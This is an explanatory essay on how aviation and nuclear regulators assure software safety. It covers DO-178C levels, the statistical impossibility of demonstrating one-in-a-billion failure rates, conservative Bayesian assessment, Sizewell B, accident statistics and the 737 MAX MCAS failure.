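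For the hardware, engineers can calculate the risk. The backup might fail without anyone noticing, since it does nothing on most flights. The FAA first expects the manufacturer to add a monitor that would reveal the failure, unless that is impractical. If some hidden failures remain possible, one accepted approach is to limit the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would need a check at least every 100 hours. If the primary fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combined probability is:

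10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A less reliable primary system, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, would need a backup with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of having already failed.

The same multiplication can't be done for the software. If both computers run the same program, one mistake can stop both, so the program must meet Level A. ARP 4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows lower levels if the two computers have independent requirements and separately developed software. The manufacturer may then develop one program to Level A and the other to a level as low as C, as long as the second program's own failures don't require a higher level. Or it may develop both to Level B. The reasoning is that a mistake in one program would no longer be catastrophic by itself, and two independent teams are unlikely to make mistakes that take effect together.

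The guideline allows two Level B programs in place of one Level A program on the basis of engineers' judgement, not failure rates. Separate teams sometimes make similar mistakes, so the lower level is justified only to the extent that the two programs are independent.

The backup in this example also protects only against a primary computer that stops. A primary that keeps running but wrongly pushes the nose down is often more dangerous. The aircraft therefore needs a monitor that can recognise a bad command and disconnect the computer that sent it, and the monitor needs its own assurance level.

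### Why software gets no failure probability

The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or a design, which can cause a failure. It gives its probability figures only for causes that are "statistically controllable". Engineers can find errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively, but they may be unable to identify every state a complex device can enter, or there may be too many to test. The FAA therefore asks for more careful development as the possible effects of an error get worse.

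Regulators treat some other risks the same way. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify errors by pilots and maintenance workers. It also exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because it could not define suitable scenarios for the calculation. For that equipment, it requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

A calculated 10⁻⁹ for the elevator computers therefore covers their hardware but not their programs. DO-178C warns that a level does not imply a failure rate, which is consistent with the rest of the system but does not settle what a Level A program contributes to the one-in-a-billion target.

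This is Rushby's puzzle. In the answer he favours, he calls a program "perfect" if it has no dangerous faults and so would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Perfection is stronger than correctness, which only means that the program meets its requirements. A correct fuel-management program might pump fuel between tanks exactly as specified and still starve an engine, because the people who wrote the requirements overlooked a situation.

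Rushby compares nuclear and aviation regulation using the product of his two factors, the chance that software is imperfect and the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second is below a threshold, typically 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. Any safety claim then depends entirely on the development process. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the Level A process would have to leave a dangerous fault in no more than about one program in a billion.

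Rushby doubts that it does. Writing before the 737 MAX crashes, he knew of no passenger aircraft that had crashed because of software, but he did know of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. From these he guessed that recent aircraft software fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although they take no credit for it under DO-178B. If that testing implicitly brings the second factor below 10⁻³, the Level A process need only achieve a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴ to explain the record:

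10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

These numbers are plausible but not measured, and Rushby admits that his short version glosses over the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. Companies do not publish the data that researchers would need to estimate either factor. On this account, a rate of 10⁻⁷ would be an average across Level A programs. Most would never fail dangerously, and a rare faulty one would fail far more often than that.

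Rushby found from incident reports that essentially all the failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Much of the work at the higher assurance levels consists of checking code against requirements, and a program that faithfully implements a bad requirement will pass those checks. He suggests adding a simple monitor that checks the aircraft's safety requirements directly during flight. Because the monitor is simple, its developers have a much better chance of making it perfect.

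### Extending the levels to machine learning

Machine learning makes it harder to check code against requirements. DO-178C assumes that people design the software and can trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network gets its detailed behaviour from training data, and nobody can trace its individual parameters to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) outlines what a new standard would need.

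The committee is now drafting that standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, and presented the seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to the slides from that meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. As in DO-178C, the objectives get stricter with the severity of a possible failure, but they go no higher than Level C. If the hazard assessment assigns Level A or B to the learned component, the manufacturer cannot use the standard. The committee chose this limit because of the uncertainties of a new technology. It plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), in a second edition.

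The draft seems to treat the failure of a learned component in two ways. The committee regards a finished model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. Yet it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. A model that finds runways in camera images and misses one in a thousand has a measurable error rate, which DO-178C does not assign to conventional software. Such a component could have both an assurance level and an error rate. The error rate would be useful only if the test images resembled those the camera captures in service.

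The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's annual report that month (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the committee's web page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has introduced a different set of levels, which grade AI systems from 0 to 3 by their relationship to the people using them. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels do not measure the severity of a failure, so a Level 1 assistant that gives a pilot bad advice during an emergency could do more harm than a Level 3 system with a trivial job. EASA therefore wants the assurance effort to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the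 system. For example, a software tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on guidance for reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Manufacturers do not have to wait for this work to finish, because EASA already applies its earlier guidance through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular certification project.

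The European proposals and the draft standard do not yet give manufacturers a settled way to develop a learned component to Level A, but redundancy might still let them use one in a critical function. Under the ordinary rules of ARP 4754A, a component that could contribute to a catastrophic failure can be developed to Level C if an independent Level A system would also have to fail. A neural network could therefore in principle help fly an aircraft if conventional software could detect its mistakes and take over.

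## Can a one-in-a-billion failure rate be shown before a system is used?

Conventional software that takes over from a neural network must itself be extremely reliable, but developing it to Level A does not establish its failure rate. Running the software and counting its failures would take hundreds of thousands of years to show that it meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Since the early 1990s, statisticians and engineers have argued about how far other evidence can substitute for such testing.

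### How long the test would take

Suppose software fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). A tester who sees no failures wants to conclude that the true rate is below r. If the rate were really r or higher, a clean run would have a probability of at most e^(−rt), so the tester keeps going until that probability is small, say 1%. For a confidence of C, the test must last:

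t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

At 99% confidence, the top of the fraction is about 4.6, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes 4.6 billion hours.

| Claimed rate (failures per hour) | Clean running on one unit, 95% confidence | Clean running on one unit, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Reliably telling this system from one ten times more likely to fail would require waiting for three failures, or about 342 years.

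The formula also works for separate trials, such as emergency shutdowns or prompts given to an AI model. Showing a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes 4,602 trials without failure, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A tester can run that many with effort. The figure assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure.

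Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. If a system handles one input a month in service and testers can try ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough even for their extreme target. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second in the air, so testers have no idle time to skip.

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which is rarely true. Strigini (2025) concedes this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post about self-driving cars, but still finds the arithmetic useful. If the evidence would be too weak to support a developer's claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic under real ones.

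### What a clean run says about the future

A developer might settle for less than 99% confidence and ask only what a clean run says about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. They first imagined an observer who considers every rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at:

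t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of running for another t hours without failure is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000, and only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. To have even odds of running for another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this observer is unrealistic, because people usually know something about how a program was developed. So they asked what someone would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has an even chance of running for a million more. In one of their examples, the observer had to start out believing that this chance was 45.8%, so the test raised it by about four percentage points. In another, the starting figure was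 49.9%, so the test added almost nothing.

### Debugging, separate programs and good process

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so the software improves during the test. A reliability-growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Such models can be accurate for modest targets, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

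Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The times for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli reached even these figures by assuming that every repair works, but a real repair may introduce a new and worse fault.

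A developer could instead have three teams write the program separately and take the majority answer. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, Butler and Finelli show that the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one team's version fails on an input, another team's version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never meet.

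Measuring how often versions fail together can also require impractically long testing. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and shared failures happen at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Testers who then assumed independence would claim a rate of 3×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore disprove independence in unreliable programs but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

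Evidence of a good development process has a similar weakness. Littlewood and Strigini treat each program that a company has developed by the same method as a trial, which succeeds if the program met its reliability target. After n successes in n trials, someone with no earlier opinion of the method would put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in ten trials give 11/12, so the next program has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old programs met their targets.

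Mathematical proof doesn't depend on samples of this kind, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Rushby found that bad requirements caused essentially all flight-software failures, which suggests that a wrong description is the larger danger in aviation.

Combining evidence from development and testing helps, because a good development record justifies a more favourable prior belief and a test without failures then strengthens it. But Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain, since the record supports only a modest prior and any feasible test adds little. In later work on self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues still describe how to combine testing with other evidence as an open question.

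Butler and Finelli thought anyone who wanted computers in such critical roles had to either accept a less demanding target or give up on measuring whether the software met the original one. They found neither choice appealing. Littlewood and Strigini thought aviation had in effect made the second choice, since it required a very low failure probability but certified software by a method that could not show that the software achieved it.

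### Confidence that the software has no faults

The strongest reply to this pessimism came partly from the same people. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply the idea of a "perfect" program to long periods of use. Let p be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and let q be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without failure is:

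p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Someone who is 99% sure that the software is free of faults can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail. This fits the requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of an aircraft type. An assessor can also plausibly make this kind of judgement, since 99% is a much more familiar degree of confidence than 99.9999999%.

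The value of q is still unknown, but Strigini and Povyakalo had worked out how to find the worst case. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free, and airlines have completed some number of flights without a software failure. How likely are they to complete the same number again? If q is extremely low, a faulty program will probably survive the second run too. If q is high, it would probably have failed already. The worst value lies in between, where a faulty program had about a 49% chance of surviving the first run:

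(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974

The assessor can be at least 97% confident of another failure-free run of the same length, compared with 50% for an observer who starts with no opinion. Almost all of the improvement comes from the assessor's 90% belief that the program has no faults.

In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby uses this approach to explain how aircraft certification could work. To have strong confidence in a given number of future flying hours, regulators should already have seen at least a tenth as many hours without failure. Manufacturers cannot fly ten million hours before certification to justify a hundred million afterwards. But a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the regulator at first needs confidence only in, say, the next six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the following six, when the fleet is larger,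 and airlines can ground the aircraft if something goes wrong.

This staged approach limits how much flying anyone has to judge safe at one time, but the original doubt remains. If the regulator is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous faults, there may still be a 10% chance that it eventually causes a catastrophe.

### Making the worst case exact

Statisticians call this method conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the mathematics finds the least favourable prediction that is consistent with them. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2011 paper applied it to a common piece of informal reasoning, in which an expert who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ treats the weaker claim of 10⁻³ as certain. The expert has said nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the software would then fail every time, so the probability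 of failure on the next demand is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

That is ten times worse than the supposedly cautious claim of 10⁻³. To justify 10⁻³, the expert would have to be about 99.9% sure of 10⁻⁵, or know something about how bad the software could be if the 10⁻⁵ claim were wrong.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the details of a prior belief can matter. In its example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough.

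Salako and Muhammad then kept only part of that belief: the probabilities that the failure rate lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. The least favourable belief that fits these three numbers concentrates on a failure rate low enough for the program to have some chance of passing the test, but high enough to pose a risk of failure in the next 46 demands. The assessor then needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many as with the full belief. If the program fails once during the test, the totals rise to 9,229 demands with the full belief and 52,320 with the partial one.

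A single failure has a more drastic effect if the assessor has stated only a probability that the software is perfect, and not how unreliable it might be otherwise. The failure proves that the software is imperfect, which leaves the assessor with no other stated belief to use. In the worst case, no number of later successes can then support any confidence in the program. Salako and Muhammad also assume that each demand is independent of the last, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from that assumption changed the results significantly.

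### Doubt about the claim itself

The same reasoning applies to whole aircraft and power stations, because the analysis behind any safety claim may contain a mistake. In a June 2025 talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asked his audience to suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to:

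0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

These percentages are hypothetical, and Strigini acknowledges that scheduled air travel is very safe. In his example, the doubtful 10% accounts for nearly all of the calculated risk, so the total would hardly change if the manufacturer improved its main claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹.

Operating without accidents gradually lowers the bound that an assessor can justify on the accident probability. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 80% sure that this probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per mission. The assessor needs about 1,000 accident-free missions to justify a bound of even 10⁻⁴. Somebody has to fly those missions while the justified bound is still much higher than the official claim.

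A backup claim can help from the first day. In Strigini's example, an analyst can show that other facts about the design keep the probability below 10⁻⁴ even if the main figure of 10⁻⁷ is wrong. Replacing 10⁻² with 10⁻⁴ in the calculation above reduces the passenger's risk to about 10⁻⁵. Strigini thinks regulators are right to favour such extra arguments, although they would be superfluous if everyone were certain of the main claim.

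### What the starting belief rests on

All these results depend on how confident the assessor was at the start. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, eight fault-free programs out of eight would justify 90% confidence in the next one, and 98 out of 98 would justify 99%. These numbers of projects are attainable, but it is difficult to know that the earlier programs were fault-free, because a program that has never failed may still have a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

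Researchers also cannot easily check whether stricter standards lead to safer software. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents. He proposes judging a standard by how much it reduces uncertainty about the software, with each higher assurance level reducing it further. Researchers could test whether a standard does this, but the result alone would not show that 90% or 99% is the right figure.

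Rushby and colleagues suggested two ways to estimate the figure for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have caught. Or they could count the programs that have been in service without such a failure. Rushby and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in both methods, and their paper proposed experiments but reported no results.

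In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and found disappointingly little progress on this kind of evidence. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the methods for a SIL showed about the finished system.

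They stood by the main conclusion of their 1993 paper, with some changes of emphasis. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so testing was now often limited by whether the test equipment could be trusted to recognise a wrong answer. They now thought good development practice was better evidence that a program was perfect than that it had any particular failure rate. They also denied having set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, which other writers often implied they had, because a reactor protection program of a few lines and a national air traffic control system have different limits.

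Some engineers had taken the 1993 argument as a reason to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether, because they thought demanding them wasted effort and encouraged self-deception. Others had concluded from it that DO-178B was right to certify software without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both. They wrote that if a calculation shows little reason for confidence in a new system, that is a benefit of the calculation and not a defect.

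More recently, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have called on companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Strigini said in his talk that a report analysing airworthiness directives, the orders regulators issue to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft, was still to come. Until someone has done such studies, an assessor's 90% is mostly expert judgement.

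### Sizewell B and Britain's limit on software claims

British nuclear regulators responded by limiting the reliability anyone could claim for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, guidelines for the industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If a plant needed more protection than that, its designers had to provide it by other means.

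A 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues describes the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor has a primary protection system that relies on software and a secondary one that uses simpler hardware. The plant's safety case originally required the primary system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts examined the development process, the tests and the analysis of the code, but could not agree that this evidence supported that limit with enough confidence.

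Reviewers therefore went back to the safety case for the whole plant. They found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for the complete protection system as 10⁻⁷ per demand. In the simplest case, where the two systems fail independently, the hardware would then need to achieve 10⁻⁴:

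10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The actual argument was more complicated because the secondary system performs fewer functions and some emergencies are more likely than others. Independence is also easier to defend here than for two programs written from the same specification.

The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Some time after the reactor received its licence, testers put the software through many realistic demands, and the results supported the 10⁻³ figure with high confidence. If the requirement had stayed at 10⁻⁴, the testers would have needed about 46,000 demands without a failure for 99% confidence, instead of 4,600.

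The lower figure left open how sure the regulators had to be. At one stage, some of those involved seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain. By the worst-case calculation, that would require more than 99.9% confidence in 10⁻⁴, unless they also had a limit on how bad the software could be. A government advisory group later discussed adding a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" alongside ALARP. Regulators had not adopted it by the time of the 2011 paper, although Britain's revised nuclear safety principles required a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software.

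Such a limit suits a reactor because simple hardware can shut it down. It is harder to apply to a fly-by-wire airliner, whose computers must keep working until it lands. Reactor designers have also set themselves harder targets since Sizewell B. In 2011, the protection system for the EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. If its designers could claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for software, they would need independent protection that failed no more than once in 100,000 demands.

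## Has aviation met its target, and why?

No test before service can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but airlines have now flown jets for almost two billion hours. Even that record is hard to compare with the FAA's target, which limits how often a single catastrophic failure condition may occur per flight hour. Industry statistics instead count accidents from every cause, including weather and pilot error, and usually divide them by the number of flights.

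### What the accident figures show

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its average for 2021 to 2025 is one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, compared with one in 3.5 million a decade earlier. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts jet traffic in 2025 at 78.3 million hours and 33.1 million departures, or about 2.4 hours per flight. At that average length, 5.6 million flights last about 13 million hours, which gives 7.5×10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour. The true figure is probably a little higher, because IATA also counts turboprops, which tend to make shorter flights.

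Boeing's data make it possible to separate out accidents caused by aircraft systems. Large Western-built jets had 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Boeing does not give the flight hours for that decade, but its running totals allow an estimate. Jets had flown 1,969 million hours by the end of 2025 and 1,260 million by the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Subtracting the earlier total, and allowing just under 60 million hours for 2015, leaves about 650 million for the decade.

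An industry group assigns each fatal accident to one main category. It put five of the 31 under system or component failure, two of them involving engines. Those five do not include two well-known crashes. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, must be in another category, because Boeing lists no system failures for airlines in Asia and the Pacific. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost engine thrust after take-off in June 2025 and crashed, killing 260 people. Investigators have not settled the cause, so Boeing and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) both leave it out.

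| Fatal jet accidents, 2016–2025 | Number | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, as Boeing counts them | 31 | 4.8×10⁻⁸ |
| System or component failure | 5 | 7.7×10⁻⁹ |
| The same, plus Lion Air 610 | 6 | 9.2×10⁻⁹ |
| The same, plus Lion Air 610 and Air India 171 | 7 | 1.1×10⁻⁸ |

The regulators who devised the target allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's catastrophic conditions combined. Even the rate in the last row is only about a ninth of that. The comparison is rough, however. The count may be too high because the system-failure category includes maintenance and manufacturing faults, and because a fatal accident may kill only one person. It may also be too low, because a runway overrun is counted as a runway excursion if a system contributed to it but wasn't the main cause.

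Showing that each separate condition stays below 10⁻⁹ per hour is much harder. If a failure had never happened on any jet since 1959, the formula for failure-free running would use those 1,969 million flight hours to justify a limit of 1.5×10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. That is not enough to confirm the target for even one condition, and no single design has flown more than a fraction of those hours. However, two accidents in a young fleet can be enough to show that an aircraft type missed the target.

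### Shooman's estimate for software

Most software failures in flight do not cause an accident, because a backup or the crew takes over. *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (Shooman, 1996) tried to estimate how often the software itself goes wrong. Shooman searched two FAA databases for software errors, one of airworthiness directives and one of service difficulty reports. The abstract, as quoted in a post to an engineers' mailing list, *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ellims, 2024), gives an average of 1.5×10⁻⁷ occurrences per operating hour across six sets of data. For the remaining avionics, which had no directives about software, Shooman put the average below 2×10⁻⁸ per hour.

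These figures are thirty years old and cover reported problems rather than catastrophes, so they can't be compared directly with 10⁻⁹. They are close to Rushby's later guess of about 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also depend on someone recognising a software fault and reporting it as one. Derek Jones, another engineer in the same thread, warned that unless somebody collects the raw data, the software failure rate will appear to be zero.

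### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS could push it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The original design could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found that this was far more movement than the original safety assessment specified (Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

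In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing rated the effect of unintended stabilizer movement by MCAS as "Major" in normal flight, two grades below "Catastrophic". According to AirInsight's account of the Indonesian findings, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the elevators alone.

That rating determined how closely Boeing had to examine the function. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a manufacturer must carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which identifies what happens if each part fails, and a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A Major condition requires neither. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the lower rating, Boeing also did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed in a simulator, or consider what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

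The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and an alert that should have warned pilots when the sensors disagreed was not working.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crew took longer than three seconds to respond and did not understand what was happening. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX.

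The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing and the certifiers had not adequately considered how likely MCAS was to make a crew lose control, and that the function should have had a backup. They found the assumptions about pilots "incorrect and inconsistent" with a Major rating, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component. America's accident investigator, the NTSB, likewise found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. In September 2019, it made seven recommendations to the FAA, covering how manufacturers justify such assumptions and how cockpits could more clearly show crews which failure to deal with first.

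According to Boeing, the MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures up to the end of 2025. There were two such losses, so it made about 7.4 million departures, or flew about 17.5 million hours if its flights were of average length. That is about 1.1×10⁻⁷ losses per hour, roughly a hundred times the limit for one catastrophic condition. The rate before the grounding must have been higher, because both crashes happened before it and many of the flights came after. Boeing does not say how many flights came before, but if a tenth did, for example, the rate was about 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly a thousand times the limit.

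### How a wrong severity rating defeats the scheme

A "Catastrophic" rating would have lowered the permitted probability from 10⁻⁵ per hour to 10⁻⁹. A fault tree would probably have shown analysts that the design relied on a single sensor, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would have forbidden that design.

More rigorous programming would probably not have helped. Daniels and Tudor point out that the MCAS software correctly implemented its requirements, which called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. A team working to Level A would have checked the code more thoroughly against the same requirements. MCAS lacked an analysis of the whole system, which the severity rating had made optional.

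Any scheme that sets rigor by severity has this weakness. The severity rating comes early and determines the failure limit, the analyses and the software level. If it is too low, a manufacturer can meet every requirement and still build a dangerous aircraft. The mistake also tends to be hard to detect, because a low rating removes some of the analysis most likely to reveal it. Severity also depends on how pilots respond to a failure, so the "major" rating was a prediction about what they would do in a cockpit full of alarms.

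### Slow change and long experience

The two MAX crashes were exceptions in a very good safety record, which has several competing explanations. The sociologist John Downer attributes the record to slow design change and long service experience rather than to calculations made before an aircraft flies. In his view, an airliner is reliable because most of its design has already flown for millions of hours on earlier models, and accidents have exposed many of the faults.

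Rushby gives similar reasons. Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and the lessons go into later standards. Passenger aircraft resemble one another, and large design changes come only every 10 or 20 years. The industry also has few manufacturers, most with long experience and a strong safety culture. He worried that this culture was weakening, because companies had begun to outsource software to suppliers without that tradition and supervise them less closely.

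Airbus's figures seem to be evidence against slow change as an explanation for aviation's safety. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The fourth, which began in 1988 with the A320, introduced fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and can keep the aircraft within safe limits. This was a large change, yet over the past ten years the fourth generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third.

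The comparison is weaker than it looks. The two figures cover only the past ten years, and both generations had already been in service for more than 25 years when that period began, so the figures leave out the early years, when a new design should be most dangerous if experience is what makes aircraft safe. The aircraft in the two groups also differ in age and may differ in who operates them. Airbus, which makes most fourth-generation aircraft, also has an interest in the result.

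The MAX can be read as evidence for or against Downer's account. Airbus counts it in the third generation because it is a revision of an older design, and keeping most of that design did not prevent the crashes. But the crashes involved the new function, where we would expect trouble if Downer is right.

### Finding and fixing faults across a fleet

Slow change cannot explain why so few faults in new software have killed anyone. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) starts by comparing the failure rate that testing can demonstrate with the accident rate in service. Testing might show that a system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. If each aircraft had 100 systems that failed at that rate, and every failure caused a crash, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of accidents was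 about 40, from all causes.

Bishop's explanation is that engineers can remove a software fault from every aircraft once they have diagnosed it. Suppose they manage to diagnose and repair a fault after one failure in ten. On average, the fault will then cause ten failures across the whole fleet before they remove it. If only one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is:

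number of faults × chance that a failure causes an accident ÷ chance of a successful fix = 1 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01

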